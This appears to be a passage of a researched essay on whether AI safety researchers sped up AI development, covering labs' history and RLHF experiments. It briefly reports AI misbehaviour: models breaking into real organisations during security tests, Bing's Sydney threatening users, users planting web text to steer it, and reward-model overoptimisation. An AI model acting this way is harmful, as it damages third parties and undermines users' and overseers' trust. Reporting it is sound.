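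### Irving takes the argument to DeepMind

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, when DeepMind was paying little attention to language models. Its leaders were scientists with strong views about which algorithms mattered. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need a body, at least a virtual one. Hassabis thought language was of limited value because a program that had only read about the world had no contact with it.

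Irving countered this with "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. It argues that people learn from contact with the world and write down what they learn, so a model trained on their writing gets much of that knowledge second-hand. According to Mallaby, whom *What just happened?* quotes at length, Irving also knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Irving could not say so explicitly, but he told his new colleagues they needed to do better.

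In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. GPT-3's release that year led the lab, which had largely ignored GPT-2, to put more resources into the approach. Gopher had 280 billion parameters when DeepMind announced it in December 2021. Irving went on to lead Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, and left further scaling to others. In 2022 DeepMind researchers corrected the rule in OpenAI's scaling paper for dividing computing power between model size and training data. They trained a model a quarter of Gopher's size on more than four times as much text, using the same computing power, and it outperformed Gopher.

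Irving's move is the clearest known case of a safety researcher carrying a capabilities idea from one frontier lab to another. The time he saved DeepMind is harder to estimate, because the lab would almost certainly have noticed GPT-3 a few months later.

Several people at DeepMind also made a safety argument for the change. They said that language models were a safer path to AGI than the lab's usual method, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Ngo thinks they were mainly rationalising what they wanted to do, since safety researchers at all three labs soon applied reinforcement learning to the language models. The argument may still have been right. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to *What just happened?* that AI could have turned out without readable text that roughly describes a model's thinking and that people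 can monitor. He believes that building AI from language models is probably a large part of the reason it has such text.

### Was anyone else about to do it?

Hao's reporting suggests that few companies were ready to spend on this scale. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT's release alarmed them in late 2022. Facebook researchers asked for similar resources but did not get them. China's big technology companies treated large language models as one project among many. Hao concludes that the race could only have started at OpenAI.

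Ngo thinks she is wrong, because chips were getting cheaper every year and someone would eventually have trained such a model for much less. Amodei's team was also only part of OpenAI. OpenAI published an essay saying that it "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after seeing consistent gains across several projects, and sought far more of it than it had planned to use. Sutskever would have pushed for scale even without Amodei.

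Removing Amodei's group therefore changes the story less than removing OpenAI does. Without the group, OpenAI would probably still have built larger language models, but perhaps in the smaller steps that some of its researchers preferred. That makes a delay on link 3 likely, though these documents cannot show how long.

### The split from OpenAI

By 2020 Amodei's sister Daniela was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. The two left at the end of that year. Fortune (2025), citing Hao's book, reports that they described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and the policy director, Jack Clark, were among those who founded Anthropic with them in 2021. Much of OpenAI's safety staff went with them.

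The people who left had helped to discover the scaling laws, which now gave them a reason to hurry. One of them told Hao that the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, so if they wanted to start a company they were "on a clock". Anthropic's founders have explained the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao thinks this was true, but that the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

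People worried about AI provided much of Anthropic's early money, which had not been true of DeepMind. Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to work on catastrophic risks, led a $580 million round in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The team that built GPT-3 could surely have raised money elsewhere in 2021, but it might have had to promise a product sooner.

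The later money came from companies with commercial aims. Amazon alone had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. In 2025 a journalist obtained a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his misgivings. He admitted that the prospect of more money could give these investors "soft power" over the company, and proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to their other requests. Because he wrote the memo for employees, it is better evidence than his public essays of how he weighed money against principle.

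### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), argued that researchers once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because there were no capable general-purpose systems to study, but that language models had removed this excuse. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that the company was creating a new kind of assistant in order to have something to align, and he finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment. His objection is serious, but it would apply to almost any experiment on a system more capable than those already available. Whether such an experiment speeds up AI development depends on what the researchers publish and sell afterwards.

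Anthropic did withhold some of its work at first. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it said it generally did not publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of accelerating the race.

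This evidence comes from the company and its chief executive. A reader of *What just happened?* who raised the episode wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake in it. If the account is accurate, Anthropic gave up a great deal. The same reader suggests that Claude might otherwise have become the chatbot his grandmother uses, and that Anthropic might have had the political influence that comes with such popularity. The delay to the race was short, because a model trained in the spring of 2022 could have started the boom only about half a year before ChatGPT did.

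The position soon became harder to maintain. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views* appeared, TechCrunch reported on a presentation to investors in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a "frontier model" ten times more capable than the best AI then available. The presentation estimated that training would take about 10²⁵ operations. *AI 2027* gives a figure twice that for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before. Anthropic was planning to catch up with its rivals as well as pass them, but it told investors things about its ambitions that it had not told the safety community.

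In 2023 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, several times ChatGPT's limit. Claude 3 followed in March 2024, and Anthropic reported that its largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. That October it released an early system that could operate a computer by itself.

Some people who had trusted Anthropic felt that it had broken a promise, but a published promise is hard to find. *Core Views* said that Anthropic wished not to speed AI up and aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities, wording that leaves a company plenty of discretion. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that if Amodei had discussed his intentions publicly, employees and outsiders could have responded when he changed course. Ngo wrote that no employee had publicly resigned over the change. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026,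 warning that AI could kill everyone.

### From follower to leader

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give the record at several dates:

| Date | Model with the highest score | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.3 |
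| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 |

OpenAI held the record on all four dates, though other companies may have held it in between. Epoch also found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speedup began a month after Claude 3 came out, but the timing is not evidence that Claude 3 caused it.

Whatever it intended in 2022, Anthropic now leads on some other measures. In late September 2026, the company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of model performance, with a score of 58, and ASCII.jp reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 56.

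Its sales grew just as quickly. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. In May 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that Amodei said first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at a pace equivalent to 80-fold a year, when the company had planned for tenfold. Reuters, citing a source rather than company figures, put annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. If that is right, Anthropic was then earning about as much as OpenAI, or more.

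Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress, has also begun to automate its own research. In September 2026 it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels until strong enough protections were in place. Amodei hoped that competitors would feel pressure to copy the policy and that binding laws would follow. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own policies, after the British government asked leading companies for them before its AI summit that autumn.

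The company loosened the policy over time. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to defining each level before reaching the one below. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections in May 2025, it had not publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson said that the earlier text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

A larger change took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a version built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Two evenly matched labs could both cite this reasoning to continue, just when a pause would matter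 most. The change makes sense if a pause by one lab only gives the lead to a less careful one, but Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023.

Anthropic has since paused some of its work. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These pauses were limited and did not stop it from releasing a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

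On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, a coordinated pace of progress between companies, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, ANI reported, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Ten days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei had asked companies to slow down together, so the launch did not contradict his essay, but admitting evaluators does not slow anyone down. He had argued in 2019 for scaling as fast as possible, and was now asking the whole industry to control its speed while leading a company with much more to lose by slowing alone.

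### "Moderate accelerationists"

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, makes the fullest case against this group. He argues that Anthropic's founders and their close collaborators were "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, people who sped AI up while offering flawed safety reasons. He puts most weight on their decisions to scale GPT so quickly and then to start a company that competed on capabilities. In his view, each decision brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing else the group did could make up for it. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

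Ellen answers the reasons the group gave at the time. Some said that another company would soon have scaled language models anyway, but he cites Hao's evidence that Google's leaders did not act. Some said that OpenAI could build the model first and make it safe before release, but he replies that papers and demonstrations alerted competitors long before any product did. Others said that using up spare chips early would prevent an overhang. Ellen replies that heavy use increased the supply, because it led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips. He also objects to Anthropic's later conduct, including its work with American defence agencies and its efforts to weaken a Californian AI safety bill, which it supported only mildly after amendments.

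He admits that the essay is not a balanced analysis, that it skips the details of safety research, and that Sutskever, Radford and others outside the safety community shared the work on GPT. His verdict also depends on his belief that nobody can keep a fully autonomous AGI under control for long, which many of the people he criticises reject. If he is right, safety research at a frontier lab has almost no benefit to offset the harm of speeding up AI. One reader who disagreed conceded that GPT-3 sped up AI with no direct safety benefit, but thinks alignment is achievable by working closely with real models. That reader therefore values slower progress in the final stretch, and labs that take the danger seriously, more than a later start.

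Anthropic defends its capabilities work on practical and strategic grounds. *Core Views* says that this work produces the models that the company's alignment researchers experiment on. In the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet, justified by the old argument that powerful AI is coming regardless. Amodei adds what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to adopt its standards.

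Ellen's first charge is stronger than his second. In 2019 hardly anyone else was proposing to train a language model on 10,000 chips, and Amodei argued for it against colleagues who wanted to go more slowly. When Anthropic released Claude in 2023, several well-funded companies were already racing, so one more competitor made less difference. The earlier decision also weakens Anthropic's defence that it must be at the frontier because less careful developers are there. *What just happened?* points out that Amodei's work at OpenAI played a big part in creating that problem.

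## Experiments: learning from human feedback and the path to ChatGPT

GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it had learned to continue a text rather than to help the person who typed it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more writing assignments. To address this, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize a score learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.

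Safety researchers did a great deal to develop RLHF for modern AI systems, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. If RLHF made ChatGPT's success possible, the safety field helped start the AI boom with work it considered alignment research.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Most people can make that comparison, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

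Developers usually begin with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate answers people have written. The model then produces several answers to each of many questions, and paid workers, called labellers, say which they prefer.

A second network, the reward model, reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Its scores have to predict the labellers' choices using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

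P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains it in two sentences and scores 2, while answer B rambles and scores 1. The formula gives A a probability of being preferred of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If labellers choose A nine times out of ten, that prediction is too low, and training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. The probability depends only on this gap, as with the Elo ratings of chess players.

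Finally, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a fairly small number of human judgements can guide a very large number of attempts.

The weakness is that the reward model is only a rough copy of the labellers' taste. A model that trains against it for long enough finds answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

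total = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the supervised model would give this answer, p_new is the probability after further training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made answer A 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is 6.9. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, A's total falls from 2 to 1.86 and A still scores higher than B. With β at 0.2, it falls to 0.62, and the model would score higher by giving answer B as often as it used to. In their tests, results were poor both with no penalty and with β at 2.

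### Why safety researchers wanted it

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, writes that he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He also expected problems with this simple version, because people often cannot evaluate the consequences of an action, and an AI that behaved well in training might later turn on them too quickly for anyone to correct it.

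He hoped to deal with the first difficulty by giving the human judges AI help. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a person who picks the winner. In another, iterated amplification, a person works with AI assistants to break a hard question into easier ones. Both need a model to learn from expensive human judgements. According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought this was impractical because it would take too many judgements. RLHF was meant to show that this basic step was practical, so that people would start working on the harder steps.

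Papers from the time support his account. In 2017 he and his co-authors tied their work to worries about misaligned AI and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The 2020 paper on summaries says it was partly motivated by concern about more powerful systems. These statements appeared years before ChatGPT, in technical papers whose readers mostly did not share the worry, so the evidence for link 1 is about as strong here as it can be.

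### Backflips and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to compare each pair. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the robots to learn nearly as well as from the tasks' own scoring formulas.

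The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the system learned most of them to some degree, but often less well than one trained on the real score. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better than standard reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, because random exploration seldom leads to overtaking another car, and the labellers rewarded any progress towards doing so.

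In these experiments, Amodei's team taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. No one had a formula for a good backflip, but the researchers trained the figure with 900 human comparisons in less than an hour. Human judgement turned out to be affordable, at least for tasks like these. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

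One failure resembled the problem the researchers were worried about. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start and none during training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. A system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

The six authors came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Amodei, Tom Brown and Shane Legg. Christiano had considered using judgements generated by a program, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people would make the demonstration more convincing.

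### Better summaries than a model ten times larger

Christiano wanted to use language models next. Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but the models at the time were too weak. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to continue the work, and it finished its first project on language models in 2019. Christiano writes that the team had to build significant infrastructure for training and running language models, since OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. That infrastructure is a less visible contribution to capabilities than any paper, and it makes the RLHF work harder to separate from the scaling work.

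After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 123,000 posts, each with a summary by its author, and labellers compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers tested how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written.

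A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. When labellers rated the overall quality of summaries out of seven, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model got full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size. The models had learned only from Reddit, but they also wrote good summaries of news articles.

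The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to like, and this accounted for about a third of their advantage over the supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. The experiment also lacked a comparison that matters more for the later dispute. The supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users wrote, good or bad, while the RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of careful paid work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries, so they could not tell how well supervised training would have done with the same care and money.

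They also tested the effect of training a model too hard against the reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while their predicted scores stayed high, and eventually people tended to dislike the summaries the reward model scored highest. Christiano's team had made an alignment problem measurable in a real system, one of the benefits he had hoped for. They had also, in his words, polished the method until it seemed "production-ready".

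### InstructGPT and its opponents

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who had been at DeepMind, took over the alignment team. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put the method into OpenAI's products, which produced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saved work because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

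The most famous result is that people preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion and no extra training. Ouyang and colleagues say that, apart from size, the two models differ only in InstructGPT's training on human data. The charts in the paper use a different baseline, scoring each model by how often labellers preferred it to a supervised version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

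This makes a large difference to the argument. The comparison shows that the whole procedure, demonstrations and feedback together, was worth more to users than a hundredfold increase in size. It does not show that reinforcement learning was worth that much, because the demonstrations alone may have done a lot of the work. For that, the direct contests between models of equal size are more useful:

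| Opponent, with 175 billion parameters | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT of the same size |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 with supervised training on the labellers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% |

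The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough way to divide the credit. An 85% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, and 73% to a gap of about 1. Demonstrations therefore accounted for roughly 40% of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and learning from comparisons for the other 60%. These figures are too imprecise to rely on heavily. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 with a good prompt would be about as good as the supervised model, but the paper ranks it lower. InstructGPT also had more human data, since it learned from the rankings as well as the demonstrations.

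So RLHF produced gains beyond those from supervised training, but supervised training had already produced a good part of the total improvement. Both sides of the later argument can cite these numbers.

The method also needed relatively little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They meant this as good news for alignment, because companies are more likely to adopt safety methods that cost little, but it would have been equally good news for a company that wanted to sell more AI.

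### Did InstructGPT know more, or just behave better?

The training often made the model slightly worse on standard academic tests. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, plain GPT-3 scored 27.5 with no examples in the prompt, and InstructGPT scored 15.2. With worked examples, the gap shrank to about two points. The researchers reduced such losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the later stage of training.

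RLHF therefore made existing abilities much easier to use, whereas scaling produced a model that could do things no earlier model could. Whether this counts as advancing capabilities depends on how broadly one reads "what AI systems can do". A customer who asks for a French story about a frog and now gets one would say that the system can do more. Christiano thinks that RLHF did little for the capabilities most relevant to catastrophe, and that any harm would have come indirectly, by making AI more useful and therefore more profitable.

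The safety results were mixed. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but showed no clear improvement on tests of bias. When prompted to be offensive, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. The researchers had told labellers to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they followed harmful requests.

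Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts".

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

While one OpenAI team worked on InstructGPT, another applied human feedback to web research. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and then had it write an answer with references. The references were partly for the labellers, who could check a claim against its source without researching the subject themselves. In a modest way, this helped people judge work they could not easily judge alone. The paper credits Christiano and Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, with suggesting the project.

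The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons of answers. People preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

WebGPT also shows how much reinforcement learning adds. Labellers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, a small advantage. The team did better with a simpler method, in which the demonstration-trained model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. People preferred the result 68% of the time. Human comparisons were valuable in both cases, but reinforcement learning was not always the best way to use them.

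John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on InstructGPT and WebGPT, and Christiano believes Schulman's team built ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it to talk with ordinary users, whereas GPT-3 had been a tool for software developers. The company released ChatGPT for free, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of.

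Anthropic also had such a system, the unreleased Claude, and in September, two months before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow could write a Google query and answer using an extract from the results, much as WebGPT had used Bing. Three companies had similar assistants within a year, which might suggest that the technology was coming regardless of what anyone in the safety field did.

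But the three projects were closely related, because Irving had taken the method from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei and Brown had taken it to Anthropic. These near-simultaneous systems show that the field could have done without almost any one of these researchers, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the whole group.

### Christiano and Habryka

Critics in the safety community had argued that RLHF would speed up AI by making it profitable. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano replied that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that developers had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would certainly have developed it by then. He added that holding it back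 would have created an overhang, and compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to making taxes more painful so that people will oppose new ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he was very confused by this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had just set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its release equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. He also objected that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half he counted between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which makes his point somewhat stronger.

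They disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had improved a lot since 2020, and that the new product was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. People had not realised how good language models had become until ChatGPT came out. He thought that a version trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have realised what the models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

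OpenAI's own products were a partial test. One commenter explained that the earlier text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, had gone through full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. One user in the discussion had found the older model unimpressive in small Turing tests and immediately noticed that ChatGPT was better at dialogue, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

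OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so RLHF may not account for every difference between them. The older model had also learned from human ratings, but by a simpler method. If it was nearly as good, that supports Christiano's claim that reinforcement learning was not essential, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without human feedback.

### Bing, and the cost of bad answers

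Habryka thought better evidence arrived in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. Users soon got it to insult and threaten them, and discovered that its internal name was Sydney. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without OpenAI's RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney was an example of a chatbot trained with the next best method, and it was "economically unviable".

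Gwern's account was a guess, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did, although neither had used RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, and users were deliberately planting text for it to find. Even if Sydney had only supervised training, its failures do not prove that such training could not produce a good chatbot.

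Ouyang and colleagues measured how often people preferred one typical answer to another, but a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care much more about its worst answers, especially when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. One commenter in the argument suggested that RLHF improves good answers modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If this is right, RLHF could determine whether a product is fit to release even if it wins only 73% of ordinary comparisons.

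Later supervised models gave Christiano some support. In 2023, researchers at Meta trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. LIMA started from a strong base model, and its developers did not have to release it to a hundred million users, so it is better evidence about the quality of ordinary answers than about reliability under attack.

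### Would others have built it?

Christiano thought RLHF would have happened sooner or later without him, but that doing it early was valuable because people could then start on the next problem. He cited Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, as someone who would have done it anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman, who had co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was also partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away if his colleagues had argued strongly that RLHF would speed up AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's circle.

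Some of the techniques came from elsewhere. Christiano and his co-authors cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and described their main contribution as making it work with modern deep learning. In 2019, before OpenAI's summarisation paper came out, Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser with a reward model based on ratings of 2,500 summaries. Stiennon and colleagues took their drift penalty from a paper by Jaques and colleagues on dialogue. Google's FLAN, from 2021, also fine-tuned language models to follow instructions, though its academic tasks were a poor match for what OpenAI's customers wanted.

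Someone would therefore very likely have discovered RLHF anyway. It is less clear when a company would have turned it into a polished system for general conversation, which took OpenAI's researchers several years of work with labellers. On this evidence, delays of a few months or of a year or two both seem possible.

The defence that others would have developed RLHF anyway is also in tension with an earlier argument for working on it. Habryka recalled that people who worked on RLHF used to justify it by saying that it probably would not happen without them. If others were about to do the same work, doing it first did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, so the early start has to have been worth more to alignment than to the companies selling the product.

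### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

When Christiano pressed him on the $10 billion, Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, the success of products could shift investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. He considered this a modest share for the most successful AI product in years.

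Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of AI investment than Habryka. Under Habryka's broad definition, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks.

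The two men had seemed to disagree completely, but their estimates were within a few months of each other, and both thought the release had sped AI up. Another commenter thought Habryka's investment totals were inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. If that is closer to the truth, either an extra $10 billion would have been a much larger relative increase, or the $10 billion was also too high.

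They also differed on how to assign credit. Christiano complained that if ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, and so are GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest and every decision by Google's leaders, the total soon exceeds the actual investment. A commenter replied that this is normal with counterfactuals. If two founders start a company and neither would have done it without the other, each can be credited with the whole company. The reply is correct, so critics can't add up the contributions of several safety-motivated recruits as if each had sped AI up separately.

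Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had probably put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI progress in that period, but not the top 10. He thought it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Readers may want to discount this because he is judging his own career, but he is also conceding that links 2 and 3 hold to some degree. His defence depends on the size of the effect and what he got in exchange.

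### When a safety score measures capability

InstructGPT's main result was that people preferred its answers. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether scores of this sort measure safety at all. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, so the criticism came from inside the field.

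They first gave 26 chat models a general capability score. Using principal component analysis, they combined results from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into the single weighted score on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched, with 100% meaning identical order.

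The study used two benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment benchmarks tracked capability about as closely as the capability tests tracked each other. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%.

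A lab can therefore improve its score on these benchmarks by training a larger model and doing no safety research. Ren and colleagues also mention an argument that "alignment" in this sense has become a matter of serving business customers, who want better code and better summaries. That fairly describes much of what InstructGPT's labellers were rating.

The study's correlations come from models that differ enormously in size and training, and larger models give better answers, so the study does not show that RLHF research is really capabilities research. In the InstructGPT experiment, which held size constant, the preference score rose substantially while several capability scores fell. Because preference scores can rise with or without a gain in capability, a high score is weak evidence of safety progress and equally weak evidence that a particular method added capability. Ren and colleagues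 caution that a low correlation would not make a benchmark good either, since an irrelevant test could also have one.

### What the early start was worth

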